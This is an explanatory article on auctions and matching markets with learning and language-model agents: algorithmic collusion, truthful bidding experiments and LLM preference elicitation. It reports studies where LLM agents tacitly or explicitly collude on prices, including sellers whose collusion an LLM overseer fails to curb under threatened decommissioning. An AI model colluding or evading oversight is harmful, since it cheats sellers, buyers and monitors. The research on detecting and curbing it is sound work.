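The low bids depend on each agent's outdated scores for bids it hasn't made recently. An auctioneer can correct these scores by telling every bidder, after each auction, the lowest bid that would have won. Each agent can then work out what each of its 19 bids would have earned and update all its scores. When both agents bid 0.35, a bid of 0.30 would have earned 0, so the score for 0.30 drops and the agents have no reason to return to it. In 500 simulations with this feedback, bids in first-price auctions rose to nearly the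 full value.

Google began giving bidders this information when it moved its ad exchange to first-price auctions. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that sharing it could backfire with more sophisticated agents. An agent that remembers recent bids could use the information to check whether its rival is keeping to a pattern, such as taking turns to win.

Feedback also helps to explain why Kolumbus and Nisan ranked the formats in the opposite order. They found that regret-minimizing agents pay competitive prices in first-price auctions but less than competitive prices in second-price auctions. Their agents always had full feedback, so their first-price result should be compared with that of Q-learners that also get full feedback, which compete too.

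The second-price results differ mainly because of the bidders' values and how much the agents experiment. Kolumbus and Nisan's weaker agent had a lower value, so it lost every auction and stopped learning. Banchio and Skrzypacz's agents had equal values, so a losing agent could always gain by bidding more. Kolumbus and Nisan also cite earlier work in which all agents bid at random for a long time before learning. Agents reach truthful bids in second-price auctions after such a phase, and the Q-learners' high starting scores produce a similar phase.

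But feedback isn't the whole explanation. Exp3, an algorithm related to multiplicative weights, also receives only the payoff from its own bid. It divides that payoff by the probability of choosing that bid, so a success with a rarely tried bid counts more. In *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2023) found that two Exp3 agents quickly learn to bid competitively in a first-price auction.

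### Are the low bids an artefact?

Bichler and colleagues reproduced the low bids of the Q-learners, then changed the settings. With starting scores of 0 instead of 100 and a constant rate of experimentation, the agents reached competitive bids. With a discount factor of 0.25 instead of 0.99, their bids were close to competitive. A Q-learner facing an Exp3 agent also learned to compete, though it took longer, as did most pairings of other common algorithms. Bichler and colleagues concluded that collusion is the exception among learning bidders.

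This is strong evidence that the figure of 0.24 doesn't apply to learning agents in general. It is less reassuring for auctions where everyone uses the same software. Banchio and Skrzypacz point out that advertisers often use bidding tools supplied by the auctioneer, so identical agents could plausibly bid against each other. A designer could also reasonably choose high starting scores, since they make an agent try every bid before settling on one.

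Another common objection, that Q-learning is too slow to matter, is weaker for online advertising than for Ruth and Tom, who would need several lifetimes to take part in a million auctions. Banchio and Skrzypacz estimate that the *New York Times* website alone could sell over 25 million advertising slots a day, or about a million an hour, though each advertiser wants only some of them. The assumption that an item's value never changes is harder to defend, because each visitor is worth a different amount to an advertiser. When Bichler and colleagues drew new values for every auction, Exp3 agents still learned the bids that standard theory predicts.

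Agents may also bid low because of what they have to maximize. Many advertisers judge an agent by return on investment, or profit per euro spent, which favours winning a few items very cheaply. Suppose two bidders have values equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the minimum price is 0.05. By Bichler and colleagues' formulas for first-price auctions, a bidder with value 1 should bid about 0.50 if it maximizes profit, but only 0.25 if it maximizes return on investment and its rival does too, even though neither is colluding. Bichler and colleagues also calculate that if only one of the two bidders maximizes return on investment, switching from a second-price to a first-price auction can cut the seller's revenue by 30%.

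Economists distinguish genuine collusion, in which agents reward restraint and punish competition, from spurious collusion, in which agents haven't explored enough to find a better bid. Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learners can't deliberately punish a rival, so their behavior isn't genuine collusion. The seller loses the same amount in both cases, but the remedy may differ.

*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) shows how researchers can try to tell the causes of high prices apart. Its tests include whether learning bidders punish a rival that undercuts them and how they bid when they ignore future profits. In two simulated markets with low demand, the agents' behaviour was consistent with tacit collusion. But their bids stayed above competitive levels even when they ignored future profits, so limits of the electricity network that weaken competition explained part of the markup.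 In a market with medium demand and large cost differences, prices were also too high, but the agents didn't punish undercutting, so market power is the more plausible explanation there.

### Language models as bidders and sellers

A language model needs no long training phase before it starts bidding, which weakens the objection about slow learning. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, repeated the two-bidder first-price auction with GPT-4, a 2023 model. In each of 24 runs, two copies of the model bid against each other for 300 rounds. Each copy's prompt contained instructions to maximize its user's long-run profit, the results of up to 100 earlier rounds, and the model's own notes. The prompt didn't mention collusion, and the copies couldn't communicate.

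Half of the runs used a prompt with a reminder that lower bids mean higher profits after a win, and the other half used a reminder that higher bids win more often. With the first reminder, each agent earned 11.5% of the item's value per round on average, so the auctioneer received about 77% of the value. With the second, each agent earned 0.6%, and the auctioneer received nearly all of the value. Both reminders are true, and a user could easily write either without thinking about rivals.

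These agents received the lowest winning bid after every round, the same feedback that made Q-learners compete. The feedback didn't prevent low bids under the first prompt, but it may still have made the bidding more competitive, since Fish and colleagues ran no auctions without it. The result is also more tentative than those for Q-learning because it comes from only 12 runs per prompt on one old model.

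Most of the evidence on language models comes from pricing games, in which two agents sell similar products and the cheaper one sells more. Fish and colleagues found that GPT-4 agents also kept prices above the competitive level in these games. They repeated the test in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, which reasons better, and prices were still too high. In 21 runs, the average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a price of 1.92 that would maximize the sellers' joint profit.

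Fish and colleagues also found some evidence that poor learning is not the only cause. They reset finished GPT-4 runs to an early round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so the fear of retaliation in its notes affected its prices. But the agents did not behave like perfectly rational colluders. Telling them to prefer early profits to later ones should have weakened collusion, yet the average price only fell from 1.689 to 1.685.

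Newer studies of pricing games suggest that neither large models nor carefully chosen prompts are necessary:

- *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports tacit collusion with a small open model of 7 billion parameters over 300 rounds. The first prices were within 5 cents of the competitive level, so the agents drifted away from competition during the game.
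- *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a second language model to rewrite the agents' general instructions after each simulation. Collusion became more stable and carried over to other settings. An operator that automatically improves its prompts for profit could produce the same result unintentionally.
- *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that two patient copies of DeepSeek-R1 raised prices by 22%, and two copies of a recent closed-source model by 57%.

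In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) studied a market in which buyers and sellers both submit offers. Five buyers valued a unit of metal at $100 and five sellers valued it at $80, so the competitive price was $90. Over 30 rounds, the market matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices, and each pair traded at the midpoint. In the main experiments, GPT-4.1 agents played both sides and were told to maximize profit. In most versions the sellers could message one another, so they could collude explicitly as well as tacitly.

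| Sellers' situation | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages, with an overseer reading them | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages, with pressure from the "CEO" | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, with overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

The "CEO" threatened to decommission agents that failed to maintain healthy profit margins. The overseer was another language model, and the sellers had been told they could lose their trading licences for colluding. Oversight lowered prices when the sellers were not under this pressure from the "CEO", but had almost no effect on prices when they were.

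Messages led sellers to ask for more, but the evidence of an effect on trade prices is weaker. The 95% confidence intervals with and without messages overlap, and both include an average price slightly below $90. Asking for more also reduced the number of trades. The averages imply roughly 40 trades with messages and 80 without, out of a possible 150. The sellers who could coordinate earned less, although the profit figures are very uncertain.

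### What an auctioneer can change

Switching the auction format is not a reliable remedy. Rawat varied the format, the number of bidders and many settings of the algorithms together, in hundreds of simulations of up to 100,000 auctions each. For Q-learners with fixed values, the format made little difference on average. Second-price auctions earned more from contextual bandits, learning algorithms that also use information about each auction. First-price auctions earned more from agents that spread a budget over many auctions. These agents hold back bids to save money, which can look like collusion in the data. An auctioneer that mistook this for collusion and switched to second-price auctions would lose revenue.

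In Rawat's simulations, having more bidders raised revenue with every type of agent. The increase was 11% of average revenue for Q-learners with fixed values, and as much as 29% for one type of contextual bandit. When agents had budgets, the size of those budgets affected revenue more than the number of bidders did. But extra competition doesn't necessarily end collusion. Banchio and Skrzypacz found that adding a third Q-learner made low bids harder to sustain, but low bids returned when the discount factor rose from 0.99 to 0.999. When the third bidder instead bid at random between 0 and 1, the two learners mostly bid 0.60 or 0.65, above the 0.50 that would have been best for them jointly.

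A minimum price, or reserve, has mixed effects. With a reserve of 0.20, Banchio and Skrzypacz's agents could no longer win with bids below that level, but they coordinated more easily on the lowest bids still allowed. While one agent is still experimenting, some of its bids fall below the reserve and can't win, so a rival bidding just above the reserve wins more often. This helps the agents settle on a low price.

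Variety among agents made Q-learners more competitive, but the evidence for language models is less encouraging. In the double auction, GPT-4.1 sellers traded at an average of $91.44 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers at $88.63. A mixed group traded at $89.37 but had the highest total profit. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* finds that pairing models of different sizes does little to prevent collusion. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) finds that mixing models doesn't change the average level of collusion, but does affect which agent sets the price and which one profits.

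An operator can also tell language-model agents not to collude. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, this instruction lowered the average price of two patient agents to about 1.04, which was 29% below the benchmark. If that benchmark is the competitive price, as seems likely from the figures, the agents priced too low and lost profit that their principals could have earned legitimately. An auctioneer can't give this instruction to agents it doesn't run, and their operators may have little reason to give it. Legal pressure may change that. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who told companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

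These simulations can't show how common tacit collusion is in real auctions. Operators rarely publish their algorithms, and Rawat argues that the main advertising platforms use budget-pacing agents rather than Q-learners. Outsiders also don't know what a slot is worth to each advertiser, so they can't tell which bids are suppressed.

The simulations also leave out the principals' reactions. If Ruth noticed that every agent was bidding 2 euros for a 10-euro lamp, she could switch to one that bids 2.50 and wins every day. Fish and colleagues cite work showing that competitors can easily exploit older learning algorithms in this way. How long Ruth would benefit depends on how quickly the other agents respond and whether their owners replace them too.

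## Laboratory experiments: do language-model agents bid and rank truthfully?

When two simulated agents both bid 2 euros for a lamp that each values at 10 euros, they may be making a mistake or deliberately keeping the price down. A single strategy-proof auction removes that doubt because bidding one's true value is best whatever the rivals do. A researcher can therefore subtract the value from the bid and treat any difference as an error.

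In all the experiments in this section, the researchers chose the values or rankings and wrote them into each agent's instructions. This tested only the second of the three links, from the report to the bid. No principal described her wishes badly, and no operator had an interest in the result. Testing whether an agent can learn a principal's values requires other experiments.

### Obvious strategy-proofness

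People often bid wrongly in second-price auctions, even though bidding their true value is the best strategy. In 2017, the economist Shengwu Li proposed that it matters how easily a bidder can see this. He called a mechanism obviously strategy-proof if, at every point where a participant could depart from honest play, the worst result of continuing honestly is at least as good as the best result of departing.

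The sealed second-price auction fails this test. If Ruth's agent bids her full value of 10 euros, the worst result is a gain of zero. If it bids 8, the best result is a gain of 10, because she gets the lamp free if nobody else bids. To see that 10 is still the better bid, the agent has to hold the rivals' bids fixed and compare its two bids case by case.

The ascending clock auction passes this test. Suppose an agent values the item at 10 and the price has reached 6. Leaving now guarantees a gain of zero, and staying can't do worse, because the agent can still leave at 10. Once the price reaches 10, staying can't bring any gain. At each price, the agent can decide correctly whether to stay without considering its rivals.

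### Sealed bids and a clock

In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested whether this difference matters to language models. Each auction had three agents, each with a value drawn at random from the whole dollar amounts between 0 and 49. In the sealed version, agents could bid any amount in dollars and cents. In the clock version, the price rose by 50 cents at a time and each agent chose whether to stay, without learning when the others left. Both versions used the same rule to choose the winner and set the price.

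The table gives the average bid minus the value, in dollars. The middle column comes from sealed auctions in which the instructions also explained the possible outcomes.

| Model | Sealed bid | Sealed bid, outcomes spelled out | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | No improvement | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −0.5 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −2.3 | −0.3 |

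All four models bid too low on average in the sealed auction, and some bids were 10 to 20 dollars away from the value. A low bid changes the outcome only if the highest rival bid falls between it and the bidder's value, so the average loss from a typical error is much smaller than the error itself. For example, a bidder with a value of $30 and two honest rivals who bids $5.30 too little loses an item that an honest bid would have won in about 12% of auctions. This costs the bidder an average of 31 cents per auction, or 8% of what an honest bidder would earn.

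Claude's sealed bids look nearly honest in the table because errors above and below the value cancel out in the averages. Individual bids missed the value by about 2 dollars on average. Some mistakes also go unseen in the clock auction, because it stops before the winner has to decide when to leave. The losing agents left close to their values, missing by 0.33 to 1.16 dollars on average depending on the model, and no agent stayed materially past its value.

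It is less clear whether the clock helps because it makes the safe choice obvious or because it replaces a number with a series of yes-or-no questions. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, kept the sealed bid and changed only its description, telling agents to think of their bid as the price at which they would drop out of a rising-clock auction. GPT-4o's average error fell from 11.8% of the average value to 6.2%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's fell from 8.1% to 7.1%, but Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose from 5.0% to 9.3%. The description accounts for part of the gain with GPT-4o, but it is not a reliable substitute for an actual clock.

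### Adding a few sentences to the rules

An operator who can't change the auction can still change its agent's instructions. Zhu and colleagues tried twenty such changes in sealed second-price auctions. One, the "payoff tree", explained that the agent wins and pays the second-highest bid if its own bid exceeds the others, and otherwise loses and pays nothing. It added that the agent's bid determines whether it wins, but not what it pays. A shorter safety statement included only that last point. Other prompts instructed the agent to reason about its rivals or gave it an attitude to risk.

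| Added text | Average error without it ($) | Average error with it ($) |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff tree | 3.20 | 1.29 |
| Safety statement | 3.20 | 1.95 |
| "Consider the worst case for each bid" | 3.24 | 3.07 |
| "What will the others do?" | 3.16 | 3.93 |
| "What do the others think you will do?" | 3.16 | 3.87 |
| All bidders are rational and know it | 3.16 | 2.13 |
| You dislike risk | 3.20 | 4.71 |

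The errors here are absolute values, so bids that are too high and too low don't cancel out. The texts that helped most told the agent something true and relevant about the rules. Asking the agent to think harder had little effect or made its bids worse, probably because an agent that starts forecasting its rivals' behavior then adjusts its bid to the forecast.

The evidence is firmer for these four models than for language models in general. The payoff tree and the safety statement reduced the average error in all four, and both effects are statistically significant as planned comparisons. Both effects narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold after correcting for all twenty prompts, and neither is significant in a stricter test that treats each model as one observation. The harm from asking what the others think is also not significant after correction.

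The last row of the table matters for delegation because a true and innocent remark about the principal can make the agent's bid worse. Ruth might well tell her agent that she is cautious. Caution is no reason to bid low in a second-price auction, since a bid equal to her value can't lose her money, but the models bid low when instructed to be cautious. When instructed to enjoy risk, Claude 3.5 Haiku bid an average of 8.40 dollars above its value.

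### Better bids without better explanations

Each agent also wrote a short plan before it bid. Zhu and colleagues searched about 14,000 of these plans for set phrases, such as a correct statement of the payment rule. When a plan named an amount, the agent nearly always bid that amount or close to it.

The most common plan was to bid a little below the item's value to keep a profit margin, which is sensible in a first-price auction but pointless in a second-price one. GPT-4o stated such a plan about as often under all three rules: in 66% of first-price auctions, 68% of second-price auctions and 60% of third-price auctions, where the winner pays the third-highest bid. In the standard theory of a third-price auction with three bidders, each should instead bid twice its value.

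The prompts that improved the bids did not replace this habit with better reasoning in the written plans. None of the 600 plans written after the safety statement repeated its point, although the bids had improved. After the payoff tree, the share of plans that mentioned the second-price rule stayed at 33%. When the prompt asked the agents to consider the worst case, the share of plans that mentioned worst cases rose from 2% to 43%, but the bids hardly changed. The explanations were therefore a poor basis for choosing among these prompts.

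Searching for phrases is a crude way to measure understanding. When a second language model sorted a sample of the plans into broad types, its results agreed only moderately with the phrase search. The plans were also short and don't reveal the computation behind a bid. The result is a reason for caution about judging an agent by what it writes, but it doesn't establish what the models understood.

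### Stronger models and an unfamiliar wording

Zhu and colleagues picked the four models, which date from 2024 and 2025, because they still made enough mistakes to study. They also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The average error of these newer models in the ordinary sealed auction was 3 cents, which left no room for the payoff tree or the safety statement to improve their bids. More than half of GPT-5's plans contained a formal argument that honest bidding is best.

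Rewording the auction rules without changing their meaning still caused large errors. The researchers replaced the sentence about the second-highest bid with one that defined the "price to win" as the highest bid by any other player and said that an agent that bids more wins and pays that price. Claude Sonnet 5 had bid exactly its value under the usual wording, but its average error rose to 8.70 dollars under the new one. In many of its plans, it correctly worked out the two-thirds rule for first-price auctions and then applied it in a second-price auction, as Ruth's agent once did. Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rose from 0.12 to 2.24 dollars, while GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were unaffected.

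These results cast doubt on 3 cents as the error to expect in practice, because marketplaces write their rules in their own words, and an agent that recognises a textbook auction may not recognise the same auction described differently.

### How the errors compare with people's

Shah and colleagues compared five models with human bidders. The human figures are approximate because most of the original data on individual bids were unavailable, and the researchers had to reconstruct likely bids from the averages and percentages in published experiments. The table gives the average distance between the bid and the bid that theory recommends, as a percentage of the average recommended bid. A dash means fewer than 30 usable bids. In the last three rows, the bidders' values tend to be high or low together.

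| Auction | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 24.8 | 27.6 | 24.1 | 27.1 | 0.1 |
| Second-price | 5.6 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Second-price, related values | 9.3 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 1.4 |
| Clock, exits hidden | 5.8 | 0.5 | – | 1.3 | – |
| Clock, exits visible | 3.5 | 0.8 | 5.7 | – | – |

The same auctions are hard for the three older large models and for people. First-price auctions are harder than second-price ones, and sealed-bid auctions are harder than clock auctions. In eight of the ten possible pairs of the five formats, the same format was harder for GPT-4o and for people. Llama-3-8B, a small model, made very large errors and, unlike people, did worse in second-price auctions than in first-price ones.

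GPT-5 mini made almost no errors in the sealed auctions, as Parkes and Wellman's argument about rational software would suggest. But there are no figures for it in the clock auction because it never completed one. It stated the best strategy instead of answering at each price, so it would have bought nothing.

Models also tend to bid too low, whereas people tend to bid too high. In a 1993 experiment by Kagel and Levin, 67% of human bids in second-price auctions were above the bidder's value, 27% were equal to it and 6% were below. Among model bids that missed the value by more than 2%, 81% of GPT-4o's and all of Gemini 2.0 Flash's were too low, but about two thirds of Claude 3.5 Haiku's were too high. Bidders who overbid sometimes buy at a loss, whereas those who underbid miss some good purchases and lower the price that the seller gets from other bidders.

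A single model's errors are also more uniform than those of a group of people. In the clock auctions, GPT-4o's and Gemini's bids stayed much closer to the recommended bid than people's did. In Zhu and colleagues' sealed second-price auctions, about 40% of the plans duplicated, word for word, another plan the same model wrote for the same value and instructions. Human bidders differ in experience and temperament, so their mistakes partly offset one another. Mistakes don't offset one another this way in a market full of copies of one agent, or in a vote where all the voters' agents share a model.

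Shah and colleagues then had GPT-4o bid in eBay-style auctions. On eBay, a bidder enters a maximum, and the site's "proxy bidding" raises the bid only as far as needed to stay ahead. The proxy is itself a simple agent, and GPT-4o chose the maximum to give it. Under a fixed closing time, the winner made the decisive change in the last scheduled period in 19 of 30 auctions. Under a rule that extended the auction after a late bid, this happened in 2 of 30. Field studies had found the same contrast between human bidders on eBay, which closed at a fixed time, and on Amazon's early auction site, which allowed extensions. The agents responded to the closing rule as people do, although the experiment used one model and a simplified market.

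### The winner's curse

In all the auctions so far, each bidder knew what the item was worth to them. Suppose instead that Ruth, Tom and Ines bid for a box of old lamps, which a dealer will buy from the winner for 60 euros. None of them knows that price, but each has an estimate that is equally likely to be anywhere from 20 euros too low to 20 euros too high.

Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 70. If all three bidders bid their estimates in a first-price auction, the winner pays about 70 for a box worth 60. This is called the winner's curse, and it happens because the winner is usually the bidder who overestimated the most. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest estimate, which averages 60, and so breaks even on average. With five bidders, the highest estimate averages about 73 and the second-highest about 67, so the winner loses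 money on average under either rule.

Bidders should therefore bid less than their estimates, by an amount that depends on how many rivals they have and how those rivals bid. This is true even in a second-price auction, so researchers can't check bids against one that is best whatever rivals do, and have to compare them with a theoretical equilibrium instead.

The models did much worse here. In Shah and colleagues' first-price auctions of this kind, the three older large models had errors of 54% to 60%, compared with 48% for people. GPT-5 mini, which had been almost perfect with known values, had an error of 30%. Every model did better under second-price rules, as people do, but GPT-5 mini's error was still 15%. Most of these figures are based on only about 30 bids each, but they suggest that near-perfect play in a strategy-proof auction is weak evidence of how well an agent will play when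 it has to reason about what winning would reveal.

*How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* (2026) studies ChatGPT and DeepSeek agents in common-value auctions. Both lowered their bids somewhat when they had high estimates, but not enough to avoid the winner's curse. Feedback from earlier auctions reduced the problem. The experiments aimed to model competition between humans and AI, but programs played the humans, some of them following the equilibrium strategy, so the results can't show how real people would fare. The more useful finding is that the equilibrium strategy may no longer be the best response when rival agents overbid, in which case a bidder's best bid would depend on which model a rival uses.

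### Deferred acceptance

Many schemes match people to places without payment. The best-known procedure is deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Suppose Ruth, Tom and Ines each want an evening class, and three classes have one place left each.

| Person | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Pottery | Drawing | Cooking |
| Tom | Pottery | Cooking | Drawing |
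| Ines | Drawing | Pottery | Cooking |

The pottery teacher gives priority to Ines, then Tom, then Ruth. The drawing teacher gives priority to Ruth, then Tom, then Ines. The cooking teacher's order makes no difference here. The procedure runs on the submitted rankings:

1. Ruth and Tom apply for pottery, and Ines applies for drawing. The pottery teacher provisionally accepts Tom and rejects Ruth.
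2. Ruth applies for drawing. The drawing teacher accepts her and drops Ines.
3. Ines applies for pottery. The pottery teacher accepts her and drops Tom.
4. Tom applies for cooking and gets the place. Nobody is left without a class, so all the places become final.

Ruth lost nothing by trying pottery first, because the drawing teacher had accepted Ines only provisionally. That is why applicants have no reason to submit a false ranking. Under the Boston mechanism, which that city's schools once used, every acceptance is final immediately. Ines would have kept the drawing place she got in the first round, and Ruth would have ended up in cooking, her last choice, so she would have done better to rank drawing first.

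Deferred acceptance can prevent a swap that both applicants want. Ruth is now in drawing and Ines is in pottery, and each would prefer the other's class. The procedure rules out the swap because Tom also prefers pottery to his own class, and the pottery teacher ranks him above Ruth. The result is stable, meaning that no applicant and teacher would both prefer each other to the matches they got.

Two other mechanisms allow the swap. Tom's application to pottery displaced Ruth and then failed, so efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance deletes that application and starts again, which gives Ruth pottery and Ines drawing. Top trading cycles lets applicants trade their first priorities, so Ruth, who has first priority for drawing, exchanges with Ines, who has first priority for pottery. Top trading cycles is strategy-proof for applicants, but efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance isn't.

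### How honestly agents rank

Zhu and colleagues ran deferred acceptance with four students and four schools. Each agent's instructions contained its own ranking of the schools, so it could play perfectly by copying the list. The instructions also mentioned which schools most applicants favoured. Four schools form six pairs, and the agents put an average of 4.2% of pairs in the wrong order, ranging from 1% for GPT-4o to 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

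A payoff tree lowered the average to 1.7%, and a statement that a rejection only redirects an application and never eliminates it lowered it to 0.2%. Asking the agents to plan one rejection ahead raised the average to 7.8%, and asking what the others believed about them raised it to 9.1%. The question about others' beliefs raised Gemma's rate from 2.6% to 14.3%. As in the auctions, the instruction to dislike risk did the most harm, raising the average to about 19%.

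Deferred acceptance has an obviously strategy-proof version for some sets of priorities, and Zhu and colleagues chose such a set. This version asks one student at a time whether a particular school is their favourite among those left. The agents made no errors by the measure used for full rankings, but that measure can't detect an error by a student who gets a place after one answer, because that student never ranks two schools. The researchers therefore also checked the individual answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku got 16 of 194 wrong, and in 13 of those it turned down its favourite school. The instructions may have contributed, because the agents were told that a refused school would stay available, although another student could take it first. Gemma got 3 of 210 wrong, and the other two models made no errors.

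Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, compared five mechanisms using Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.2 with its reasoning switched off. Five applicants competed for five places, and every agent knew everyone's preferences, which made profitable lies as easy as possible to find. For the first two rows of the table, the researchers reused the instructions and preferences from an earlier experiment with people.

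| Mechanism | Strategy-proof for applicants | Honest rankings, models | Honest rankings, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | About 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted version | No | 87% | About 70% |
| Choosing in random order | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |

The models were more honest than people in all three. Theory would suggest more honesty under ordinary deferred acceptance than under the efficiency-adjusted version, and the models followed this pattern, but people did the opposite. The last row is only a rough comparison, because the human figures come from experiments with different instructions.

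The agents didn't always rank honestly under strategy-proof mechanisms, however. Under top trading cycles, Gemini's share of honest rankings was mostly between 70% and 90%, lower than under the efficiency-adjusted version. GPT-5.2 was honest more often under top trading cycles than under the efficiency-adjusted version. Under top trading cycles, applicants can't gain from ranking falsely, but they can harm others by doing so. When everyone ranks honestly, the mechanism leaves no swap that would benefit some applicants without hurting another, but in some of the job-market trials it achieved this less than half the time.

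The agents' skill at misreporting their preferences also varied by mechanism. Under the Boston mechanism they often submitted false rankings, and those who did frequently got a better place. False rankings often backfired under the efficiency-adjusted version, even when the preferences allowed one that would have helped. GPT-5.2 was less truthful when the instructions were about jobs than when they were about schools or nurseries, although the underlying problem was identical.

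Even imperfectly honest agents reached stable matches more often with a central mechanism than without one. When Hoshino and colleagues let agents negotiate with randomly assigned partners, at most 60% of the matches in any setting were stable, compared with at least 86% under deferred acceptance. Agents that could choose whom to approach did better than those with random partners, and in a few settings they reached a stable match almost every time.

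Some agents named the mechanism or its best strategy in their reasoning, although the instructions contained neither. Hoshino and colleagues conclude that publishing clear accounts of a mechanism's properties could help future models play it well. That may work for procedures that textbooks cover at length, but Claude Sonnet 5's two-thirds bids also came from a textbook. And if a marketplace uses a new mechanism, models have no such literature to recall.

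## Experiments on elicitation: how well does an agent learn what its principal wants?

The agents in the bidding and ranking experiments could read their principals' values in their instructions. An agent working for a real person has to find out those values, usually by asking. Economists and computer scientists call this preference elicitation. *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning* defines it as asking bidders about their preferences to best divide a set of goods.

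The task gets hard when people care about combinations of items. With 20 items for sale, Ruth could win any of 1,048,575 bundles. If she needed ten seconds to value each one, she would take about four months, working nonstop.

### Bids on bundles

A combinatorial auction accepts bids on bundles as well as on single items. Suppose an auction offers a lamp and a shade. Ruth would pay 10 euros for both, 6 for the lamp alone and nothing for the shade alone. Tom already has a lamp and would pay 7 for the shade. The best division gives Ruth the lamp and Tom the shade, for a total value of 13. If Ruth had to bid on each item separately, she could win the shade without the lamp and pay for something worth nothing to her.

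A bidding language is a fixed format for stating such values. In the XOR language, a bidder lists bundles with a value for each and wins at most one of them. The auctioneer values an unlisted bundle at the highest value listed for any bundle it contains. Ruth's complete bid has two entries (both items 10, lamp 6), and Tom's has one (shade 7). This language can express any preferences as long as an extra item never makes a bundle worth less, but the list can get very long. If Ruth wanted 20 items whose values simply added up, she would have to list every possible bundle, about a million in total.

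An agent can learn what its principal wants by asking her two kinds of question. In a value query, the agent asks what a particular bundle is worth to her. In a demand query, it shows her a bundle and a set of prices, and asks whether she would prefer another bundle at those prices. According to *Machine Learning-Powered Combinatorial Clock Auction* (2023), real auctions mostly use demand queries, partly because people find value queries harder to answer.

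No choice of questions works well in every case. *Learning Strong Substitutes Demand via Queries* (2020) cites a proof that finding the best way to divide the items can require communication that grows exponentially with the number of items. But an auctioneer often needs only a small part of what bidders could tell it. In *Effectiveness of preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions*, Hudson and Sandholm (2002) found that the share of the full information their methods had to collect shrank towards zero as the number of items grew.

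### An auction that asks only what it needs

*Applying Learning Algorithms to Preference Elicitation* (Lahaie and Parkes, 2004) adapts methods that computers use to learn an unknown function. Such a learner can ask for the function's value at one point, which corresponds to a value query in an auction. It can also submit its current guess and receive a counterexample if the guess is wrong, which corresponds to a demand query. Suppose the current bid of Ruth's agent implies that she should be happy with a bundle at certain prices. If she prefers another bundle at those prices, the bid must contain a wrong value for at least one of the two.

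Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, ran Lahaie and Parkes's auction as follows:

1. Each agent submits an XOR bid, which may be empty at first.
2. The auctioneer finds the division with the highest total stated value. It charges each person, for any bundle, the value that her own agent's bid implies.
3. Each agent checks whether its principal is happy with her bundle at these prices.
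4. The agents of unhappy principals correct their bids, and the auction returns to step 2. It ends when everyone is happy.

| Round | Ruth's bid | Tom's bid | Provisional result | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty | Empty | Nobody gets anything, and every bundle is free | Each would rather have both items |
| 2 | Both items 10 | Shade 7 | Ruth gets both for 10 | Ruth would rather have the lamp alone, which still costs her 0 |
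| 3 | Both items 10, lamp 6 | Shade 7 | Ruth gets the lamp for 6, Tom the shade for 7 | Both are happy |

After round 1, Tom's agent learns that the lamp and shade together are worth 7 to him and that the shade alone is also worth 7, so it drops the lamp from his answer and bids only on the shade.

If people answer accurately and care only about value minus price, this auction always ends with the best division. The number of questions depends on the number of items and the length of the finished bids, not on the number of possible bundles. This helps Ruth and Tom, whose bids are short, but not someone whose bid needs a million entries.

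### A language model between the bidder and the auction

Huang and colleagues compared an agent that follows this fixed procedure with three that use a language model. They measured efficiency, the total value of the division as a percentage of the best possible total.

| Agent | Interactions per person to reach 75% efficiency |
|---|---|
| Fixed procedure, with value and demand queries only | 10 |
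| Language model chooses the queries | About 10 |
| The same, and the model also guesses values it hasn't asked about | 4 |
| The same, plus one open question at the start | 2 |

The improvement came from having the model guess, and from an open question that gave it more to base its guesses on. Letting the model choose the questions did not help.

The model reads the conversation so far and estimates what each remaining bundle is worth to its principal. To form a bid, the agent multiplies each estimate by 0.75, then goes through the bundles from smallest to largest and lists each one whose reduced estimate exceeds the value the bid already implies. Suppose Ruth has said only that the two items together are worth 10 to her, and the model guesses 8 for the lamp alone. Her agent lists the lamp at 6, and the auction finds the best division a round earlier.

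The reduction is a safety margin, because Ruth pays what her agent bids, but it isn't always enough. If the model guessed 10 for the lamp alone, the agent would list it at 7.50, which is more than the lamp is worth to her. Ruth might not get a chance to object, since the model may also report to the auction, without asking her, that she is happy.

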